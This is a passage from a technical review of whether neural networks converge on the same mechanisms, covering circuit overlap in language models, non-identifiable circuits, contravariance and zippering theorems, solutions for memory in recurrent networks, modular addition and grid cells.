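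Here too, the result depends on the null model. For most tasks, ablating the circuit of heads and MLPs did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of each. But when circuits were found with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit did almost no more damage than ablating another task's circuit. The comparison with random sets shows that these components are important, but only the comparison between tasks shows that they are important for nearly every task. In one model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. Addition was a partial exception. In pairwise comparisons with the other tasks, ablating only the components in the addition circuit that the other task's circuit did not share reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks.

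The search method also affects which circuit researchers find. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of nodes they share by the number that appear in either. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the average overlap was 0.56 between the circuits EAP-IG found for different tasks, but only 0.23 between the circuits the two methods found for the same task. If the circuits are of equal size, they share about 72 percent and 37 percent of their nodes, respectively. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. A survey that uses one method throughout could therefore find the same circuit in many places partly because the method favours certain components.

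Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found much less overlap between tasks than Li and Subramani did. They compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half of the tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and half concerned its use, such as reasoning or recalling facts. Circuits overlapped little between the two groups, and they also overlapped little among the tasks concerning form. The results may differ from Li and Subramani's partly because Hanna and colleagues define a circuit by its connections, and two tasks can use the same heads but connect them differently.

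Hanna and colleagues got a different result when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for the form of language performed other tasks of that kind better than tasks in the second group. Circuits can therefore have similar abilities while sharing few parts. This could happen if a model has several sets of parts that can each perform the same computation and the search finds a different set for each task.

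### When several circuits fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that many explanations can fit even a tiny network. They trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

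Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". An intermediate step in a formula matches a group of neurons if changing the neurons has the same effect on the output as changing the step. This is a stricter test than ablation because it checks intermediate steps as well as the answer. They tried two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each.

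The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the decrease was no longer significant beyond four gates. This fits the idea that a network has less unused capacity when it must perform more tasks.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the data. The explanations of these networks are not identifiable in this sense, which affects claims of recurrence. Suppose one team looks for the first formula in 20 networks and another looks for the second. If every network fits both, each team will report that its own algorithm recurs in all 20. A search that always selects the smallest circuit could also find the same form in every network, while one that selects at random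 among equally good circuits could miss a form that all the networks share.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. Their largest example, part of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by testing more interventions, since two circuits that respond identically to one kind of change may respond differently to another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that remain. To test for recurrence, researchers could then check which of these explanations fit every trained network and rule out those that fit untrained networks equally well.

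### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's internal representations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If p is the share of comparisons in which the model's own variant is closer, the score is

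1 − |2p − 1|.

If the two models use the same algorithm, p should be near one half, which gives a score near 1. If a model's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

A test of the method used six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. Each program was converted into a transformer, with 100 variants of each. Models that ran the same program had high scores. The average was 0.43 among the four sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

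They then applied the method to a task in which a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and that Pythia models, another family, share a different one. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

This result agrees with the earlier studies, but models in the same family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their representations similar whatever algorithm they use. A harder test would compare models from different families that use the same algorithm. The method also requires knowing which parts of a model lie outside the circuit. Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier studies, so their result depends on those studies having identified the circuits correctly.

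### Dynamical motifs

In recurrent networks, researchers can compare how activity changes over time instead of which parts carry it. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on up to 15 tasks in which the network responds to a stimulus according to a rule. Apart from noise, the activities h of the network's units follow

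τ dh/dt = −h + σ(Wh + Vu + b),

where u is the current input, W, V and b are learned, σ is a nonlinear function, and τ sets the speed. A fixed point is a steady state of the activity for a given input, and it can be stable or unstable. Driscoll and colleagues define a dynamical motif as the pattern of activity around a set of fixed points that performs a particular computation.

In one task, the network receives a direction, stores it during a delay and then responds in that direction. During the delay, the network's activity settles on a ring of fixed points, and its position on the ring encodes the direction. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates so that this position controls the output. To check that it was the same ring, researchers changed the input from "remember" to "respond" in 20 small steps and found a ring at every step. A network that had also learned to respond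 in the opposite direction used the same ring for both tasks.

Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs, which suggests that the sharing was not just a result of the first networks having few units. When the researchers allowed only positive activity, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and disabling a cluster impaired performance only on the tasks that used its motif. Most of Li and Subramani's circuits of attention heads and MLPs failed a similar test.

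Comparing fixed points avoids the need to match neurons, as Krauss and colleagues had to, because a ring of fixed points remains a ring however the units are numbered. Driscoll and colleagues found that fixed points consistently persisted as the input changed and that different tasks often shared them, but the arrangement of the fixed points varied. This reuse across tasks within one network is not the same as recurrence across networks.

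Some evidence suggests that brains also reuse components. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks and found that the same patterns of neural activity represented relevant information in more than one task. This does not show that brains use the same fixed points as the artificial networks. In The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, the neurobiologist Mac Shine expects a mouse's solution to be far more complicated than a simple recurrent network's, but thinks the motifs give researchers a useful idea of what to look for.

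## How far a task determines its solution

When Driscoll and colleagues trained recurrent networks to remember a direction, the networks stored it on a ring of fixed points. Other teams have found the same ring. The task may allow no other solution, or training may rarely find the alternatives. Finding more rings would not show which is true, so some researchers have tried to prove that solutions to a task must be alike, while others have looked for solutions that differ.

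### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins (2021; final version 2024) argued in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that harder tasks have fewer solutions. They call this the contravariance principle. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background. Far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into 1,000 categories, so two networks that can both do this are more likely to work the same way. The principle would explain why networks trained on photographs resemble the primate visual system, which had to solve a similar problem.

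Cao and Yamins count task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. This definition makes the principle a tautology, as they acknowledge, because the solutions to A are a subset of the solutions to B. But the remaining solutions needn't be more alike. Suppose the solutions to an easy task lie on a line at positions 1 to 10, and only those at 1 and 10 also solve a harder task. The number of solutions falls from ten to two, but the average distance between two solutions rises from 3.7 to 9. The definition also leaves most pairs of tasks unranked. Networks that recognize faces usually can't recognize speech, and vice versa, so neither task counts as harder than the other.

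Neuroscientists often simplify a task to make it easier to study, but Cao and Yamins warn that, by this principle, a simplified task may have many unrelated solutions. They recommend using hard, natural tasks and networks just large enough to perform them. They also accept that a structure can be universal in nature for other reasons. Development may have allowed only one solution, or evolution may have found one of several by chance and kept it.

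### Weak and strong alignment

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the principle into theorems about when two networks must match. In the networks they consider, each unit applies a nonlinear function to the weighted sum of its inputs. One such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Two networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if a single linear formula converts A's weighted sums into B's for every input:

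z(B) = T z(A) + a,

where T is a fixed matrix that loses no information and a is a fixed vector. They are strongly aligned if each unit in A has its own counterpart in B, with the same value up to a constant factor. Strong alignment is much more demanding. If A has two units with values p and q, and B has two units with values p + q and p − q, the networks are weakly aligned but no unit in one matches a unit in the other.

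After a ReLU, the signals that A sends to its next layer bend where p or q crosses zero, while B's bend where p + q or p − q crosses zero. A linear formula cannot move a bend, so if the next layer uses these units, the two networks can't be weakly aligned at that layer too. Therefore, if two networks are weakly aligned at two consecutive layers, the units that produce the bends must match one to one.

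A ReLU unit counts as "used" if its weighted sum crosses zero for some of the inputs and the next layer gives it some weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure the difficulty of a task by m, the smallest number of used units with which a network of the given architecture can keep its loss below a chosen level. They define m separately for each layer. If a layer of A has d units and the two networks are weakly aligned at that layer and the next, then

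share of A's units with a match in B ≥ m/d.

In a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output, each ReLU unit can bend the output at one point. A target curve with 12 bends therefore requires at least 12 used units, and m is 12 if the network has to reproduce the curve exactly. In a hidden layer of 16 units, at least 75 percent must have a match in any other network that fits the curve. In a layer of 120 units, the guarantee drops to 10 percent. More units may match, because every used unit has a counterpart, but the task guarantees only 12 matches.

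The bound therefore depends on network size as well as the task. It also assumes that the networks are already weakly aligned at two layers, which is much of what a theory of convergence should explain.

### The zippering theorem

A second theorem requires alignment at only one layer. Suppose that two networks give the same outputs, each a weighted sum of the signals from the last hidden layer. If no unit in that layer duplicates another or cancels out with others, there is almost always only one way to write the output as such a sum, apart from the order and scale of the units. The two networks' last hidden layers must then match unit by unit. The values in those layers are themselves weighted sums of signals from the layer before, so the same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn.

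Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering, a name from a study by Thobani and colleagues of image-recognition networks trained from different random starts. The networks were close to weakly aligned before each nonlinear step, less so after it, and close again before the next.

Real networks never give exactly the same outputs, so there is also an approximate version. If e is the mismatch at the last layer compared, the share of units in an earlier layer that match with accuracy θ is at least

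1 − e² · P / ((1 − θ)² d).

P is the product of L² over the layers in between, where L limits how much an error can grow from one layer to the layer before it. If e is 0.1, θ is 0.9, d is 100 and L is 2 at every layer, the formula guarantees that 36 percent of the units match three layers back, where P is 64, but guarantees nothing four layers back, where P is 256. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these constants for real architectures, so it is unclear how far back the guarantee extends in practice.

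The theorem has three main assumptions. The two networks must consist of the same kind of layers, though their widths and depths can differ if the layers still correspond. They must already agree at some layer, such as the output. They must also be minimal, meaning that no layer contains redundant units. Even then there are exceptions, though weights chosen at random would almost never produce one. Trained weights are not random, but Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptions, and they leave the question open.

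The zippering theorem depends on the networks being minimal and does not include the difficulty measure m, so it would apply equally to two minimal networks that perform an easy task. It supports the claim that harder tasks have more similar solutions only if harder tasks leave networks with fewer redundant units.

Minimality is also the most doubtful assumption. When researchers ablate part of a language model, other parts sometimes compensate, which suggests some redundancy. Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d is probably moderate or high in real networks, because language models keep improving as they grow and so must be using the extra units. This argument is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. They suggest estimating m by pruning units or retraining narrower networks.

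Both theorems extend to transformers, with a restriction. Attention heads and the units inside MLPs can match one to one, but individual coordinates of the residual stream need not. Researchers comparing two transformers should therefore look for corresponding heads, as they do in surveys of induction heads.

### Remembering one number

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, studied a task so simple that they could work out much of its range of solutions mathematically. A network receives a brief pulse of size z and has to output z after a delay τ. Its output at any other time doesn't matter. The activities x of its N units follow

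dx/dt = −x + Wx + bu(t), with output y = cᵀx.

Here u is the input, b sets how the input enters the network, W contains the connections between units, and c sets how the output reads them. Time is in units of the decay time of an unconnected unit. The network performs the task if

cᵀ e^((W − I)τ) b = 1,

where I is the identity matrix and the exponential describes how activity spreads and decays during the delay. A network of 100 units has 10,000 recurrent weights and only this one equation to satisfy, so it has an enormous number of solutions.

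Qian and Pehlevan asked which solution is best if the network also has to keep a cost low. They fixed the length of c at 1 and minimized

total activity + λ(‖W‖² + ‖b‖²),

where total activity is the sum of the squared activities over all time, and λ sets how much large weights cost relative to activity.

If only weights matter, the best solution uses a single pattern of activity that lies along c and sustains itself. With a recurrent weight w, this pattern decays at the rate 1 − w. To leave an output of 1 after the delay, b must have a squared length of e^(2τ(1 − w)), so the weights cost

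w² + e^(2τ(1 − w)).

For delays longer than 1, the cost is lowest as w approaches 1, where the pattern hardly decays. Qian and Pehlevan proved that no stable network does better. They call this pattern a persistent mode.

If the only aim is to minimize total activity, a persistent mode is wasteful because it stays active throughout the delay and long afterwards. A chain of N units does better by staying almost silent until the moment of recall. Each unit excites the next more strongly than it was excited itself, so a tiny signal entering at one end grows at every step and reaches the output at time τ. The total activity is about πτ/N, so doubling the length of the chain halves it. No network of N units can go below τ/N.

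The table applies these formulas to a delay of 3.

| Network | Squared weights | Total activity |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, no recurrent weight | 403 | 202 |
| One unit, recurrent weight 5/6 | 3.4 | 8.2 |
| One unit, recurrent weight 0.99 | 2.0 | 53 |
| Chain of 100 units | more than 200,000 | about 0.09 |

All four networks recall the number correctly, so the task alone does not explain why a network has a persistent mode or a chain. Even penalizing activity does not single out the chain. Qian and Pehlevan constructed another network from many oscillations that cancel until time τ and then briefly add up. Its activity is about 2.3τ/N, slightly lower than the chain's. In both this network and the chain, many modes amplify the signal for a short time.

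Noise adds a further constraint. If S measures how strongly random disturbances in the units affect the output, then

total activity × S ≥ τ².

S must be at least 96 for the chain in the table, whereas it is 3 for the single unit with a recurrent weight of 5/6. A network that uses less activity is therefore less reliable.

### How gradient descent breaks the tie

Ordinary training has no explicit cost for weights or activity, but it still favours some solutions. Qian and Pehlevan analysed gradient descent on the delayed-recall task, starting from small random weights. Early in training, the input, output and recurrent weights line up along one direction, then grow together until the network gives the right answer. The result is a single mode with small weights, close to the solution that minimizes the weight cost.

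For delays longer than 2, however, this process makes the recurrent weight exceed 1. With a delay of 3, it ends at about 1.1. The output is then correct at the moment of recall but keeps growing afterwards, which does not increase the loss because the loss is not measured at later times. Training reaches the true minimum only if the experimenter keeps the recurrent weights stable.

If a researcher trained a hundred such networks, gradient descent and the small starting weights would produce a single mode in every one. The task doesn't require a single mode, as the chain shows, but the researcher might conclude that it does because all the networks agree.

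The same trade-off appears in nonlinear networks. When Qian and Pehlevan penalized mainly weights, tanh networks stored one of two values in stable fixed points. When they penalized mainly activity, the fixed points disappeared and the networks used brief, carefully timed activity instead. They also trained networks to reproduce one signal recorded from the motor cortex of mice during a memory task. Networks trained with noise and an intermediate penalty on activity best predicted the signal beyond the part used for training. The brain may therefore use a solution that ordinary training would rarely produce.

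### How much trained networks differ

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of recurrent networks and found that their dynamics were largely universal. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, later found more variety. They began with a two-neuron network that had to move from one state to another in a fixed time. After training 10,000 copies from random starting weights, they found three kinds of solution. Depending on its starting weights, a network settled near the target, circled close to it, or passed through it and then faded.

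Turner and colleagues then trained 400 larger networks on each of three tasks. In one, the network had to measure the interval between two pulses and wait equally long before responding. Some networks timed both intervals with the same sequence of activity, while others used a different sequence for each. This difference was already visible on the trained intervals. Other features appeared when the networks were tested on longer intervals, such as a second response when the second pulse came after the network had already responded. For each task, the 400 networks fell into a handful of types. Turner and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the earlier study to the choice of tasks and to their own use of unfamiliar inputs.

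Networks trained on the same task can share some features and differ in others. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. In every network, a distinct group of neurons produced the slowest rhythm, but the way the networks switched between rhythms varied across training runs.

Neuroscientists call this variety solution degeneracy. Huang, Singh and colleagues measured it in 3,400 networks trained on four tasks (*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2024). For each condition, they trained 50 networks to a similar loss, then measured how much the networks differed in their activity over time, their weights, and their errors on longer trials. One task was to remember the latest signal on each of several channels, which they made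 harder by adding channels.

| Change | Activity over time | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike |
| Training that reshapes the network's features more | more alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty that simplifies the weights | more alike | more alike |

Lengthening the delay in a memory task or requiring an additional output made activity more similar across networks, as adding channels did. This is good evidence for the contravariance principle at the level of activity, but the weights became less similar. Huang and colleagues suggest that a harder task moves the weights further from their random starting values, so networks with different starting weights end up further apart.

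Yamins and Nayebi say that their theory predicts this pattern, because many sets of weights can perform the same computation, for example when units are reordered, rescaled or redundant. Reordering can't explain the result, since Huang and colleagues matched the units before comparing weights. Rescaling can't either, because these networks used tanh, and a tanh unit computes something different if its inputs are doubled. Redundant units could explain it, but the zippering theorem assumes that there are none.

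The theory also doesn't explain the effect of network size. Adding units to a network without changing its task lowers m/d, and therefore the minimum similarity the theory guarantees, yet the larger networks were more alike. This doesn't contradict the bound, but something else must have made them similar. The result also complicates Cao and Yamins's advice to use networks that are just large enough.

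### Looking for solutions that training misses

These measurements cover only the solutions that training finds. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for others. They trained one network normally, then trained a second on the same task with an added penalty, which was high if the second network's activity could predict the first's, excluding the part that directly drives the output. They penalized a third network for resembling either of the first two.

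For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, varying the random start and the size of the starting weights. In each task, all 40 learned the solution that earlier studies had reported, while the penalized networks learned different ones. When the task was to remember a direction, the ordinary networks had the familiar ring of fixed points. The second network had no ring and instead kept the direction in activity that rotated throughout the delay.

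The ordinary networks usually performed better under the training conditions. In the direction task, the second network did better when noise was high and the delay was long, but worse when the delay was short. This rules out the claim that any recurrent network that can remember a direction must have a ring of fixed points, but not a narrower claim about networks as accurate as the ordinary ones under the training conditions.

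### What a task-demand explanation has to specify

The delayed-recall example is consistent with the theorems because its main network is linear. With no nonlinear units, m is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. But the example conflicts with Yamins and Nayebi's speculation that brains are close to minimal because that saves energy. In the delayed-recall task, reducing activity favours a network with far more modes than the task needs. Saving energy can therefore push a network away from the smallest solution, depending on whether activity or connections use more energy.

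A task-demand explanation has to state exactly what the network must do, because a small change in the task can change which solutions are possible. Suppose the linear network had to hold its output at exactly z from time τ onwards, instead of matching it once. After a pulse, the network's output is a sum of terms that grow, decay, oscillate or stay constant. The sum can stay constant only if one of its terms is constant, so every solution must contain a persistent mode. Neither the chain nor the oscillating network would work. Perfect adaptation similarly requires integral feedback because its output must also be exact.

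How far a task determines its solution depends just as much on the permitted error. Qian and Pehlevan's nonlinear networks had to hold their output only approximately and for a limited time, and some did so without fixed points.

The explanation also has to specify the architecture and the level at which solutions count as the same, since Huang and colleagues found that similarity in activity and similarity in weights can change in opposite directions. If several solutions remain, the explanation has to identify a quantity that differs between them and give independent evidence that the network is under pressure to reduce it. If a structure appears only because gradient descent tends to find it, the explanation is about training, not the task.

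The proof that one-layer transformers need to be very large to perform induction meets the first two requirements, but it does not determine whether a head matches tokens or positions. Researchers could look for further alternatives by training a transformer with a penalty for resembling one that has ordinary induction heads. If the penalized transformer predicted text equally well by another method, the task would not require those heads. If it failed, that would be weaker evidence that the task does require them, because the training might have missed an alternative.

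## Two tested explanations: modular addition and grid cells

Researchers have tested explanations of two other recurring structures more thoroughly than explanations of induction heads. One is the set of sine and cosine waves that networks learn when trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The other is the grid cell, a neuron that fires at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around, and that some trained networks reproduce. Researchers proposed that the task accounts for the structure in both cases, which has held up fairly well for the waves but not for grid cells.

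### Adding numbers on a circle

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a chosen modulus p, much as hours do on a clock. With p = 12, for example, 10 + 5 = 3. A network receives two numbers, a and b, and gives each of the p possible answers a score. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer that had learned this task and found that it arranged the numbers around circles. On one of these circles, a number a has the coordinates

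cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p),

where the frequency k sets how far round the circle each step goes. The network adds the two angles and gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is highest when c is correct.

Suppose p = 5 and the problem is 3 + 4. With k = 1, each step is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, or 144 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. With k = 2, each step is 144 degrees.

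| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Average of the two | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer, but averaging their scores widens the gap between the right answer and the next best from 0.69 to 1.25.

Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A neuron that squares its input can provide the products, since (u + v)² = u² + v² + 2uv.

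### Why waves give the largest margin

Many other sets of weights also solve the task. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that networks learn waves because waves give the largest margin. The margin for one problem is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score, and a network's margin is its smallest gap over all problems. Doubling every weight increases the gap without improving the method, so they compared networks whose weights have the same total size.

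Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, a prime modulus above 2, and a dataset of all p² problems. The largest possible margin is

√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)).

In any network that reaches it, each neuron's weights form waves of a single frequency, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

A neuron has one set of weights for each input and one for the output. Its average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of the strengths of the three waves at that frequency. If a neuron's weights are split equally between two frequencies, each wave has 1/√2 of the strength it would have with a single frequency. Each product is then about 0.35 of the single-frequency value, and the two add up to 0.71, so the neuron contributes 29 percent less to the margin. The network still benefits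 from having different neurons use different frequencies, as the example with p = 5 shows.

The theorem has two limits besides the architecture. It uses an unusual measure of weight size, the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, and it describes the best network, which gradient descent might not find. Morwani and colleagues therefore trained networks with a small penalty on this measure. The networks approached the predicted margin, and nearly all of each neuron's input weights were at one frequency. With the more common ReLU neurons and an ordinary weight penalty, the share at one frequency was typically around 90 percent.

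This is strong evidence for an optimality explanation. The theorem compares waves with every other choice of weights, including those that solve every problem correctly without waves, and the trained networks matched a numerical prediction, as Orzack and Sober's test requires. The method also worked on new tasks, such as combining rearrangements of five objects. Morwani and colleagues derived a different set of features and a different margin for that task, and trained networks again approached the prediction.

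The prediction that every frequency occurs does not extend to all networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) found that networks use far fewer frequencies if they have more than one hidden layer or learn their own vectors for the input numbers. For p = 59 the theorem gives 29 frequencies, but earlier studies of networks with learned vectors found only three to seven. McCracken and colleagues proved that a few frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from the others by a reasonable margin. With p = 59, five random frequencies have at least a 90 percent chance of giving the right answer a total score of 5 and every other answer less than 4.5. With a modulus of 5,900, nine frequencies achieve the same proportional gap. In their experiments, too, the number of frequencies grew roughly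 with the logarithm of the modulus. They do not know why networks switch from using all the frequencies to using a few.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small design changes seemed to produce different algorithms. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and varied how much attention could depend on the input. Networks with ordinary attention tended to add angles, which the team called the clock algorithm, while those with fixed, equal attention tended to average the two numbers' positions on the circle.

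The midpoint of the two numbers lies on a line through the centre, and each possible answer has its own line. The regions closest to these lines look like slices of pizza, hence the name of the second algorithm. Its score is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor is close to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, like 1 and 7 on a clock, because their midpoint is then near the centre and provides little information about the answer. Using several frequencies compensates for this because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8 percent, compared with 91.4 percent with three circles.

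Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are different algorithms. They grouped the neurons in the first hidden layer by frequency and examined each group's total inputs before the nonlinear step. Each neuron's input is roughly a wave in a plus a wave in b. The group's inputs form the disc of the pizza algorithm if the two waves have the same phase, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if the phases are independent.

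Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Transformers with ordinary and with fixed attention both produced discs and had very similar phase distributions. Two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type, also produced discs. A network that received the two input vectors side by side, instead of added together, produced a torus. Since a disc is a flattened torus, the researchers place all four designs in one family.

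This is good evidence that the supposed clock networks do not add the angles before the hidden layer, but it does not explain every difference that Zhong and colleagues measured. In their pizza example, a small change to one input's vector affected the scores in nearly the same way as the same change to the other input's vector, with a similarity of 99 percent. The similarity was 33 percent in their clock example.

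McCracken and colleagues describe the shared algorithm even more broadly, as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, 10 is the only number in that range with remainders of 3 and 10. Similarly, a neuron with one frequency responds to a set of possible answers, and combining several frequencies leaves only one answer. Nearly any network that combines waves of different frequencies would fit this description. The claim is informative mainly because it also predicts how many frequencies networks need.

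Some networks may not use circles at all. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy on new problems, only 34 percent passed their test for circular input vectors, as did 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones. The cut-off was strict, so some networks that failed may have had nearly circular vectors, but in others the vectors formed lines or more complicated curves. These networks challenge the idea of a universal algorithm more seriously than the pizza networks do, because they may lack the waves.

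### How training selects the waves

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a network gets from random weights to waves, which the margin theorem does not describe. The analysis covers squaring neurons with small starting weights. Each neuron begins with a random mixture of all frequencies, which grow independently at first. A frequency grows faster if it is already strong and if the phases of its input and output waves are well aligned. The frequency with the best initial combination of strength and alignment soon dominates the neuron.

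In their main experiment, with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, each of the 11 possible frequencies became dominant in some neurons. The random initialization therefore determines which frequency a neuron learns, but each neuron ends up with a single frequency from many different starting points. The explanation for why a neuron ends up with only one frequency has the form of an equilibrium explanation, while which frequency it learns depends on history. Theories of squaring neurons also seem relevant to ReLU networks, because a trained ReLU network still answered every problem correctly when He and colleagues made its neurons square their inputs instead.

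When trained on three quarters of the problems, the network first memorized them. It could then solve a withheld problem if it had trained on the same two numbers in the opposite order, but it failed on problems that were new in both orders. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, then removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and accuracy on the problems new in both orders rose. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. This result fits the margin explanation, in which a preference for small weights favours single-frequency neurons.

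*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that starting an analysis by splitting the weights into waves assumes that waves are relevant. It instead derives the waves from statistics of the training data, and proposes using this method to predict what networks will learn on other tasks, such as XOR. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that the waves emerge one at a time. However, its experiment encoded the input numbers with three cosine waves, so the result is better evidence about how frequencies emerge than about why networks use waves.

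A more general theory of classification, based on neural collapse, does worse at explaining modular addition. In neural collapse, a trained network spreads its p categories as far apart as possible, which takes p − 1 dimensions. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), this contradicts the two-dimensional circle that networks learn for modular addition. But the conflict depends on how many frequencies the network uses. Each frequency takes up two dimensions, so a network with all (p − 1)/2 frequencies uses p − 1 dimensions. In the example with p = 5, all the wrong answers are then equally far from the right one.

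### Grid cells and the task of tracking position

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a part of the mammalian brain that sends input to the hippocampus. As an animal explores an open area, each grid cell fires when the animal is at any corner of a lattice of equilateral triangles. The cells form groups, called modules, whose members share the same lattice spacing. Each module's spacing is typically 1.2 to 1.5 times that of the next smaller one.

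Animals can estimate their position from their own speed and direction, which is called path integration. In 2018 Banino and colleagues reported that a network trained to do this developed units resembling grid cells. Such results suggested that the demands of the task explain grid cells, or at least that path integration naturally leads to them.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, connected these results to older models in which a pattern forms because neurons excite close neighbours and inhibit more distant ones. Their networks had to report position through a set of output units, each with a preferred place. The target activity for a unit was a bump around that place with a shallow trough around it, which researchers can make by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one. If the narrow bump has width s and strength A, and the wide one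 has width S and strength B, then in one dimension the dominant pattern repeats at a distance of 2π/q, where

q² = 2 ln(BS³/(As³)) / (S² − s²).

If the wide bump is twice as wide and a quarter as strong, the pattern repeats about every 9.2s. Without a trough, the dominant pattern is uniform, so no lattice forms. In two dimensions, keeping the units' activity non-negative favours a triangular lattice.

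### Testing 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated square 2.2 metres wide. They varied the architecture, the nonlinear function, the training method and the targets. A network succeeded if its average error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for a triangular pattern. Most networks tracked position well, but few had units that passed this lenient test.

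The targets mattered most. Target units with a trough produced lattices only when Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the two bumps as a difference of softmaxes.

| Target for the output units | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Coordinates | no |
| Simple bumps | no |
| Bumps with a trough, both parts equally strong | no |
| Bumps with a trough, strengths varied within the range the theory allows | rarely |
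| Difference of softmaxes, all units alike | yes, for suitable widths |
| Difference of softmaxes, varied widths and several bumps per unit | no |

In the fourth case, only one of 1,086 runs did as well as the networks with suitable softmax targets, and two other runs with the same settings but different random starts did not. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that some earlier papers described equally strong bumps, but their code used the difference of softmaxes.

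The last row is important because the output units are supposed to represent place cells, which are cells in the hippocampus that fire at particular places. Real place cells vary in the size of the area where they fire, and many fire in more than one place. Networks with similarly varied targets tracked position just as accurately but had no grid cells.

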